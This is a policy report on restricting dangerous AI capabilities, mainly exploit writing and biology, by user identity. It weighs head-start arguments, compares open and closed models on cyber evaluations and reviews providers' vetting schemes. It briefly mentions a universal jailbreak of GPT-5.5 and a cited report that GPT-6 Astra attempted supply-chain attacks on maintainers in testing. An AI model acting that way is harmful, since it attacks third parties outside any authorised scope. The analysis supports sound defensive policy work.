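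Models make some of this work faster. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours trying to speed up a training script, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a single engineering task with an easily measured goal, so it provides little evidence about how much models help people choose what to research.

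Anthropic restricts help with building frontier models by topic. Its classifiers pass requests on this subject, such as designing the systems that train these models, to an Opus model. The company worries about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards.

Checking users' identities would help little. An anonymous individual can't build a frontier model without enormous computing power, which is a barrier here as the laboratory is in biology. The organisations that have this computing power are mostly well known, and many have strong models of their own. The harm is also indirect, and nobody can say how much harm one "incident" would do. On present evidence, the capability fails the test for restriction by identity, though it would be worth reassessing if a model crossed Anthropic's threshold.

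### Copying a model's abilities

A developer can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Distillation is dangerous because it can spread every capability on the list, though it isn't a model skill itself. If a rival copies a model's ability to write exploits and then publishes the weights, anyone can use that ability despite the original developer's restrictions.

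Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude. When its classifiers flag such an attempt, Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5. Each request may look ordinary, so the company has to look for suspicious patterns. But people who want to copy a model can spread their requests over many fake accounts.

Restricting mass copying would burden few legitimate customers, so it easily passes that part of the test. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, and few other customers need the number of answers that copying requires. Some academics collect answers on that scale for research, but a provider could make exceptions for them. The restriction does worse on r, the share of attackers kept out, because a copier needs to succeed only once. Identity checks help by making each additional account more expensive, but the provider still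 has to detect copying by customers who pass them.

### How the candidates compare

The list below ranks capabilities by how clearly restriction passes the test, based on the evidence of late 2026. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows could easily change places.

| Rank | Capability | Restricted by user identity? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answering questions specific to biological weapons | Blocked by default, with exemptions for trusted users at Anthropic | Passes: the loss could be catastrophic and almost no legitimate users are excluded |
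| 2 | Writing difficult exploits and carrying out intrusions | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Passes: measured uplift is large and specialists can prove who they are |
| 3 | Answering questions specific to chemical weapons | Blocked by default, with exemptions for trusted users at Anthropic | Passes: few legitimate users, though a smaller worst case than biology |
| 4 | Copying a model through its outputs | Mainly by behaviour | Passes on cost, but determined copiers may get through |
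| 5 | Advanced research biology | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Passes only if vetting keeps wrongful exclusions low; uplift is uncertain |
| 6 | Scanning other people's compiled programs, and attacking cryptography already in use | Yes for compiled programs, at Anthropic | Reasonable case, but requests are hard to separate from honest research |
| 7 | Most other chemistry | Together with biology, at Anthropic | Probably fails: too many legitimate users for the harm averted |
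| 8 | Automated AI research | No; Anthropic blocks some topics for general users | Fails for now: the actors who matter are rarely anonymous |
| 9 | Finding flaws in source code | No | Fails: weaker models find most of the same flaws and defenders lose too much |
| 10 | Fraud and persuasion | No | Fails: nearly everyone has a legitimate use and alternatives are plentiful |

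## How long a restriction works before similar models are available

The strongest objection to restricting access to a model is that attackers can wait for a similar one that nobody restricts. Anthropic largely accepts this objection. In August 2026, it wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. This claim of a head start has four premises. The restricted model must be better than anything attackers can already use. Rivals must be likely to catch up, because otherwise the developer could keep the restriction in place and nobody would need to hurry. Defenders must fix vulnerabilities in that time, and the fixes must still protect people once attackers have caught up.

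Delaying attackers' access to a model has value even if defenders don't use the time to make repairs. In the worked example, the restriction averted $60 million of harm a year at a cost of $50 million, so six months of it would produce a net benefit of $5 million. That gain stops once attackers have an equivalent model, and only repairs can provide a benefit after that.

### How far ahead the restricted models are

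The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly compares open-weight models with older closed models, whose weights are private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from February. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which summarises a separate study, gives a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

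The lag depends heavily on the skill. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. But it could not fully exploit any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading US models fully exploited about 20.

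| Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks that test one skill | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Nearly 7 months |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 5 months |
| Finishing The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 3 months |
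| Fully exploiting browser flaws | Kimi K3, July 2026 | None of the leading models | Not matched when tested |

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 solved some of the company's long attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The best closed models were still clearly ahead on the hardest tests. Their lead is longest in writing difficult exploits, where the case for restriction is also strongest.

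The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused its developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling Anthropic's Claude. A model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few exploits if Claude's safeguards had blocked them. If this is right, restricting an ability also slows rivals who would otherwise copy it. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how it trained the model, and the company may have put less effort into exploits.

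Open models can trail closed ones by fewer months while the difference in ability grows. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can finish on their own. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the slower pace, a lag of six to ten months meant that the best closed models could finish tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open ones could. At the faster pace, a lag of four to seven months means they can finish tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. So although the lag was shorter, the open models were probably no closer in ability than before.

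Attackers can make up for some of this by spending more. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. In the study that found the 5.7-month lag, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT‑5.3‑Codex a larger budget on the tasks it had failed. The task length at which it succeeded half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At that study's rate of progress, the same gain would take about ten months without the extra budget, which is longer than the lag. Open models may gain less from a larger budget, though. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled.

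### When rivals caught up

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month point was 2 December, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast, but OpenAI had a model in that class sooner than predicted.

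OpenAI had nearly caught up before Anthropic made the prediction. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT‑5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, and that AISI took this as a sign that recent progress was not limited to one family of models. Epoch AI's broader index still put Mythos Preview ahead. Mythos Preview's lead in exploit writing lasted less than five months. It ended in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

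When a rival releases a similar closed model, only attackers who can get past its safeguards can misuse it. According to The Decoder, AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Skilled attackers may therefore gain similar capabilities as soon as a rival releases a strong model, while novices have to wait for an open model or buy access from someone else.

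Meanwhile, the best models have moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports a median cost of $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reports that nobody was defending the network and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

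The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. With a lag of four to six months, this would happen between early January and mid-May, though it could take longer if open models remain unusually weak at exploits. A developer can test each new open model on the restricted ability and reconsider the restriction once one matches its own model, without relying on such forecasts.

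### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws much faster than they could repair them. By 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. In total, it knew of nearly 1,300 serious flaws that nobody had visibly repaired.

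There were reasons to expect improvement. People who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before publishing it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably also patched flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched.

Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which seems hard to reconcile with one in seven of the 530 reported flaws having been patched. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. Maintainers had also received some of the reports too recently to act on them.

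Companies, which didn't have to wait for a volunteer, repaired their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Claude Security was then running on the publicly available Opus 4.7, so they didn't need the restricted model.

By autumn, software makers were issuing patches at a record rate. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone and that major suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These figures cover repairs but not the number of known flaws, so the backlog may have grown or shrunk. A new count of the original 530 would be more informative, since all of them had passed the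 90-day mark by 20 August. In August, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help patch open-source software, but credits pay for a model's work, and maintainers were mainly short of time.

People must then install each patch. Suppose defenders take two months to find, confirm and patch a flaw, and an open model catches up after four to seven months. That leaves two to five months to install the patch. If hospitals update a piece of equipment once a year, and their updates are spread evenly over the year, only 17% to 42% of hospitals will have installed the patch when the open model arrives.

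### How a patch can help attackers

Once a software maker releases a patch, anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one, and the changed lines show roughly where the flaw was. For open-source software, the programmer's explanation of the change is often public too. People who find flaws usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, but this delay gives little protection against someone who can work them out from the patch.

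Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take considerable skill, which protected people who were slow to update. Mythos Preview reduced that protection when it wrote working exploits for Linux flaws that developers had already fixed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when it is exploited keeps shrinking. In the hospital example, if an attacker already has a model that can write the exploit, unpatched equipment is at risk from the day the patch is released, months before the open model arrives.

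A successful head start therefore creates a temporary danger. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession. The danger will be greatest if open models can write difficult exploits while many organisations have yet to install the patches. Leaving the flaws alone would not be safer for long, because attackers with a similar model would eventually find many of them.

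### How long repairs last

A patch permanently removes a flaw from every machine that installs it, but a better model may find flaws that the previous one missed. Mozilla's engineers kept finding new bugs in Firefox with each version of Mythos. A head start still helps defenders, because attackers with open models are catching up with what defenders were using several months earlier. If defenders have fixed nearly everything the older model could find, attackers who get its equivalent will find much less. They will still find some flaws, because repeated searches with the same model can turn up different ones and programmers keep writing new code.

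If a developer restricts each new model for a few months, defenders get a head start each time, but they also have to repair a new set of flaws before the next model arrives.

Some systems will never get a patch because their makers no longer support them. Horne criticised organisations that keep running such old products to save money. A head start helps these systems only if their owners use it to replace them or disconnect them from the internet, which they could have done before Mythos Preview existed.

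### What attackers used in autumn 2026

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that British officials saw in autumn 2026 did not require the restricted abilities. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined automated hacking software, originally written for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The software worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that the weaknesses it exploited were not new, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect.

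Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in patches. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because AI-assisted attacks could have risen sharply from a low base, and organisations may take weeks to discover and report a break-in.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, an extortion attack from the summer in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. A specialist at Sysdig, the security company that uncovered the attack, thought someone with no experience of extortion software could run a similar one. However, the agent made basic mistakes. It may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it encrypted the victim's data in a way that made recovery impossible, which gives a victim little reason to pay.

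Japan's figures show a much steeper rise but are weaker evidence of its cause. Companies reported 830 breaches to the country's privacy regulator in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate from April to June, when they reported fewer than 200 a month. The total since April had reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year.

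These numbers count reports, and many customers of a cloud provider may each report the same attack. Publicity may also have prompted companies to look harder for breaches. Nippon.com says AI is believed to have played a role in many of the cases but gives no count. *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions* (Gooding, 2026) offers more direct evidence, since researchers linked particular intrusions to attackers who used AI, but it covers only the intrusions they traced. Even if AI caused the entire rise, it would be impossible to tell from the totals whether the attackers used open models, resold access or something else.

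The autumn attackers may have used familiar weaknesses because restrictions kept the best exploit-writing models out of their reach, or because so many organisations had left known flaws open that they didn't need anything better. Mishcon de Reya cites a Verizon report in which attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Many of these vulnerabilities may have had patches available. The NCSC found that even hackers with links to foreign states often relied on such flaws.

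### Whether restriction leaves most defenders weaker

Critics worry that restrictions only briefly delay determined attackers while leaving most defenders without the best tools. Anthropic's own figures partly support them. In June, it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access.

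That ratio exaggerates the loss, because Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. When a partner fixes its software, it protects many organisations that never had access to the model. But a supplier can't fix a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection in a customer's network, and the NCSC warned that attackers can now find such weaknesses in minutes.

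Defenders can often find the weaknesses used in the autumn attacks with a public or open-weight model, as the attackers did, so being excluded from Mythos probably did little to weaken most defenders against those attacks. Exclusion will matter more once open models can write difficult exploits, because a hospital that has never worked with such a model would have to learn while attackers were already using one.

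Defenders also need longer than attackers to put a model to work. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, made this argument in September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's model can check whether an exploit has worked and try again if it fails. A defender's model changes live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule could shut down the business, so a person has to weigh each change. This delay is a good reason to give defenders a head start and to admit more of them early, since those who start late may still be learning to use the model when attackers get a similar one. The NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they control the networks that attackers are trying to enter.

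### Evidence that would separate the two views

The best test of the head start will come when an open model can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview. If the head start worked, attacks through previously unknown flaws should then rise much less against software whose makers had early access than against similar software whose makers did not. If attacks rise equally against both, the early repairs achieved little. If attacks hardly rise at all, repairs may have spread widely enough to protect everyone, or a lack of exploits may never have been what held attackers back. Researchers could tell these apart by running the open model on old and current versions of the same software. If it can exploit far fewer flaws in the current versions, the repairs are part of the explanation.

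Anthropic chose its partners for their importance, which also makes them attractive targets, so simply comparing them with all other organisations would be unfair. A better comparison would be between organisations that narrowly gained access and those that narrowly missed it, or between the partners from April and similar ones from June.

Investigators could also record which model an attacker used in each serious breach, and whether a patch was available. If most attackers got in through flaws with patches that were months old, slow installation was the main problem, and wider access to a model that finds more flaws would have helped little. If they often used flaws that an excluded defender could have found with the restricted model, the critics would have a strong case. If they bought access to the restricted model, the developer's vetting failed before any rival caught up. Even without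 knowing anything about attackers, developers could usefully publish the share of the flaws they reported that remain unpatched after 90 days.

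## How providers vet people and organisations that ask for access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each exempt some users from their restrictions, so they must decide whom to trust. Stricter vetting raises r, the share of malicious users a restriction keeps out, and usually also f, the share of legitimate users who lose access. A useful check raises r much more than f.

### From application to monitored use

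Anthropic has published detailed rules for its Cyber Verification Program, so an application to it makes a good example. Imagine a penetration-testing firm of twelve people that wants Claude to write exploits for its tests. It applies for Red Team Access, the middle of the programme's three tiers. (A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission.)

An administrator at the firm requesting access signs in to Anthropic's portal, verifies their own identity and the firm's, and then has to prove that the firm does the work it claims to do. Anthropic accepts a single proof from an established firm, such as a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability or an accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testers. A smaller firm without such a proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised qualifications,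 and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers links to registries and certificates that it can check itself, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

The firm also declares that it meets certain security standards, such as running background checks and using only devices it controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is currently causing delays. If the firm already qualifies for the lowest tier, it can use that tier while it waits.

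Once Anthropic approves the firm, the administrator has to set up a separate workspace and add only members of the team named in the application. The tier allows up to 75 people. If the firm goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. Anthropic normally records what the team does so it can look for misuse.

The firm still can't test clients' networks, which is its main job, because the tier covers only work on its own systems. For client work it needs a further approval for each service it sells, which takes about another week. If Anthropic turns the firm down at any stage, the firm can apply again after seven days. This is fair to an honest firm that sent the wrong document, but it also gives a dishonest one repeated chances to find evidence that Anthropic will accept.

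### What each check establishes

A photo ID and a live selfie link an account to a living person. A banned user can't return just by creating a new email address, and investigators who trace an attack to the account have a name to investigate. Neither check reveals the person's intentions or stops them from lending the account to someone else.

An employer or university can supervise the user, and OpenAI relies on this in its biology programme. Each customer must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name a person who oversees access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Most customers must also cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. This gives the institution a financial reason to supervise its staff, which an ID check can't do. But approving an institution can let in more people than intended. On Anthropic's Team plans,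 for example, approval applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

A track record is hard to fake because it takes years to build. It shows that the applicant is skilled, and perhaps that they have behaved well when observed. But a skilled applicant who turns malicious can do more with a model than a novice could.

The provider can't confirm a stated purpose in advance, but it can compare what the user later does with what they said they would do. For example, it would have reason to question a company that asked for help analysing malware and then used the model to probe a foreign power grid. OpenAI's biology terms treat false information in an application as a serious breach of contract, so OpenAI can remove a customer for lying without proving that the customer planned any harm.

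Providers also check the applicant's own security, because an attacker could steal a login from someone who passed. Software usually connects to a model using an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic makes approved users replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require login methods that resist phishing. Anthropic's systems enforce some of these rules automatically, but the company relies on the applicant's word for others, including background checks.

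Location mostly indicates what pressure a user might face. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the chance that someone will divert the capabilities elsewhere or that a government will force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An individual can easily disguise their location with software that routes traffic through another country, so where a company is registered is better evidence than where its traffic appears to come from.

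More checks don't always make a scheme much safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them malicious, and that each of five checks stops half of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones. If the results of the checks are independent, only about 3 malicious applicants pass all five, while about 2,240 legitimate ones fail at least one. But an attacker who can get a false identity can often register a company too. If the same 50 well-resourced attackers pass every check, the last four checks stop no additional attackers and still turn away more than 1,700 additional legitimate applicants. A developer should therefore combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as an identity check and a review of the applicant's public work, since an attacker with a stolen passport may still lack a five-year record of public bug reports.

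### The current schemes

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran its verification programme alongside Project Glasswing. The programme served a wider group of security professionals than Glasswing did (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), but it loosened safeguards only on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The new version adds Mythos in every tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
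|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
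| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

To qualify for Specialized Access, even a company that runs a power station must show that it has permission to attack such systems, and it must list the work it can't do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review.

When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, it already had an invitation-only route for researchers who needed more permissive models. Individuals can join the scheme. The blogger George Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* having enrolled before applying to Anthropic's equivalent. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up by April. Eight were banks or investment firms and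 most of the rest were large technology or security companies, so OpenAI should have had little difficulty confirming who they were.

In August, OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its security programme, and offered a new model only to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory entry, reports that Red customers need further approval for GPT‑6 Cyber and must use single sign-on, a central login that lets an employer end a departing employee's access everywhere at once.

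OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help prevent the model from moving from a client's network into someone else's. It helps less against a malicious user who has passed vetting, because that user sets the scope.

The biology schemes admit users more cautiously. OpenAI's accepts only organisations and covers the company's mainstream models. Applicants who need GPT‑Rosalind, its most capable biology model, must apply separately. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered free subscriptions to laboratories whose lead researcher could prove their position at an academic or nonprofit institution. Passing this check did not stop Anthropic's Fable models from refusing professional biology questions. The company was building an access programme with the US government, but only the first few participants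 had joined.

In September, Anthropic promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* to open enrolment to scientists soon. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invitation-only. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply.

| Scheme | Who may apply, and numbers where known | What it unlocks | Prohibitions, conditions and grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
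| OpenAI, cyber | Individuals and organisations; 17 companies named in April 2026 | Fewer interruptions to security work, and specialised cyber models for customers with higher approval | No data theft, malware, or destructive or unauthorised testing; the usual usage policies still apply |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations only | Legitimate biology research on mainstream models | Only the uses OpenAI has approved; OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary, without a refund |
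| Anthropic, cyber | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three; about 200 organisations in Glasswing as of June 2026 | Looser cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | No mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference; Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life scientists; first participants joined by August 2026 | Mythos for biology research | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default to monitor safety |
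| Google, Fairwind Program | Partner organisations; more than 650 members | Google's dedicated cyber models | Partners must authenticate each user and track what employees do with the model |

Outsiders can learn little from the numbers about how well the vetting works. A scheme with 650 members might have turned away ten applicants or ten thousand. To estimate f, an outsider would need to know how many legitimate users were turned away and how many never applied because they expected to be.

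### Two ways to choose users

Advocates of differential access would start by rating each cyber defender on criticality, meaning how many people and essential services depend on it, and on maturity, meaning how well it can protect and use the AI tool. Microsoft scores high on both. Many power companies are critical but score low on maturity because they rely on old equipment and have few security staff. Independent researchers are often mature but score low on criticality. The advocates call them force multipliers because they find flaws in software that many others use.

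Critical organisations get priority, whether or not they are mature, followed by force multipliers. All must first meet a minimum standard that includes reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour, and some way of monitoring how staff use the model. A power company that can't meet the standard can still benefit through suppliers and security contractors that have access. This arrangement is sensible because the companies that most need help are often the least able to keep a powerful tool safe.

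*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) suggests sorting a model's answers into risk categories and publishing the credentials a user needs for each one. Everyday answers would need no credentials. Answers about advanced cybersecurity, advanced bioengineering or chemical synthesis would need an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. A third party would check these credentials.

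When a classifier places an answer in a restricted category with high confidence, the system refuses unverified users and names the missing credential. In borderline cases it answers them but keeps a more detailed log for later review. Verified users get their answers without interruption, though the system still logs them. Clearly harmful requests remain blocked for everyone. Wybitul is particularly concerned about attackers who split a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones. Refusing each piece would frustrate honest scientists, but a credential check can stop unknown users from collecting the pieces without interrupting scientists' work.

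One way to compare the proposals is by how each would treat a hypothetical lone bug hunter known only by a pseudonym. The hunter has reported flaws in open-source software for six years, has dozens of public credits under the same pseudonym, and lives on the rewards companies pay for such reports.

Under the ranking proposal, the hunter counts as a force multiplier and can get access after the operating system makers and banks. The developer would check the hunter's identity at sign-up and again before each use of the advanced features, and would log the work in detail. The developer would therefore know who is behind the pseudonym. The hunter would also be among the first to lose access if a new model turned out to be much more dangerous, because force multipliers are numerous and hard to oversee.

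Under Wybitul's initial version, the hunter could use the model for ordinary programming and would sometimes get answers to borderline questions. The model would refuse advanced security questions and tell the hunter to provide an institutional email address. The hunter doesn't have one, and six years of good work would not be accepted in its place. Wybitul leaves the choice of credentials open, though, so a developer could also accept a public record of responsible reports.

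Anthropic's current programme falls between the two. The hunter can apply as an individual, show a passport and get Defense Access, perhaps within two days. That is enough to confirm that a flaw is real, but writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. Anthropic also asks applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying, so credits under a pseudonym may not help unless the hunter can prove the pseudonym is theirs.

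The two proposals can be used together because they solve different problems. Ranking applicants is useful when places are scarce, as they were in the first months of Project Glasswing, or when someone has to decide which hospitals to help first. Once there is room for everyone, low rank is not a good reason to refuse a harmless applicant. Matching the answers users can get to their credentials scales to millions of users, but it favours people backed by institutions, and Wybitul concedes that it creates unequal access.

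### Giving customers the result instead of the model

A provider can avoid much of this vetting by giving customers only the model's output. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm. In an output-only product, the customer uses an interface built for one task while Mythos runs in the background. The customer receives, for example, a list of suggested patches, but cannot ask for an exploit.

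For each flaw it finds, Claude Security gives the customer a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve the fix before anyone applies it. Customers who want to discuss the fix with a model must use one that their organisation can already access.

Anthropic is extending the approach to other companies' products. In early October it was accepting applications only for managed services, in which a security firm's staff run the model for a client. It has since begun accepting some products that customers operate themselves, provided the customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. These products are limited to defensive work, and Anthropic must be able to keep the data.

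Anthropic (2026) also launched free, regular scans for open-source projects that opt in, and a programme that sends engineers to help companies protect power grids, water systems and transport. The engineers are needed because a report of 300 flaws is of little use to a water company with nobody to fix them. Anthropic acknowledged that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of attacks enough.

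Advocates of differential access suggest stricter limits for the most dangerous models. On request, the operator could use such a model to attack a defender's network as a hostile state might, then report how the attack got in. The defender would learn its weaknesses without anyone outside the operator using the model.

Output-only access is safer only if the customer controls the software that the model examines, because a vulnerability report on someone else's software can be used to attack it. The provider therefore needs to verify that the customer controls the code, which may be easier than verifying who the customer is. An open-source maintainer can prove control without giving their name by making a change that only a maintainer could make.

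This arrangement does little for bug hunters, because they look for flaws in other people's software. Providers still have to decide whether to trust each bug hunter or penetration tester who asks for access.

### Lessons from banks, DNA suppliers and pathogen laboratories

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. A bank establishes who a customer is, who really owns a company and what transactions to expect, and it reports activity that doesn't fit. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients and are supposed to make similar checks. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all.

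A criminal who can approach thousands of firms needs only one of them to be careless. AI developers have an advantage because very few companies offer the strongest models, but they lose some of it each time they let another reseller or product give customers access to those models.

The wider results of KYC look poor. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money. This suggests that many criminals get past the checks, but it doesn't show whether the checks are worthwhile, because the figure leaves out crimes they deterred.

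Banks have also responded to the rules by dropping whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones and companies that send migrants' wages home. Checking these customers can cost more than the bank earns from them. An AI developer has the same incentive to neglect independent researchers, who pay little and may take as long to vet as a large company.

Companies that make DNA to order often compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and look more closely at the customer if they find a match. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had used simple methods to disguise orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them the pieces. The pieces were harmless on their own. But a supplier that checks customers only after an order looks suspicious won't catch a malicious customer whose order seems ordinary.

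Wybitul's system has the same weakness, because a user who gets an advanced question past the classifier never has to show a credential. Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoid this by checking people before loosening any safeguards.

The US system for licensing work with dangerous pathogens is much stricter. Laboratories must register and pass inspections, and the FBI checks each person who will have access, repeating the check at least every three years. The law excludes some people, including citizens of countries the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Attacks with these pathogens are so rare that nobody can measure how many the system prevents.

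Licensing is weakest against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with authorised access. Ivins died before a trial could test the evidence, and some scientists dispute the conclusion. Congress tightened the rules after the attacks, and Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the cost of each published paper on the affected pathogens had since risen two- to fivefold. Funding also surged in those years, which may explain part of the increase.

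AI developers could reasonably copy two features of the pathogen system: it checks individuals as well as their institutions, and it repeats the checks. Anthropic currently leaves background checks on red team members to their employers. The full system would be impractical for cybersecurity because it covers thousands of people in a few hundred laboratories, and far more people need advanced cyber abilities.

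### What vetting costs the people it excludes

Independent researchers lose the most under the current rules. Individuals may not apply for Red Team Access, and a small firm without one of the standard proofs needs two qualified testers, so a consultant who works alone can't get it. Yet people working alone find many serious flaws. Advocates of differential access estimate that tens of thousands of skilled independent researchers could help secure open-source software.

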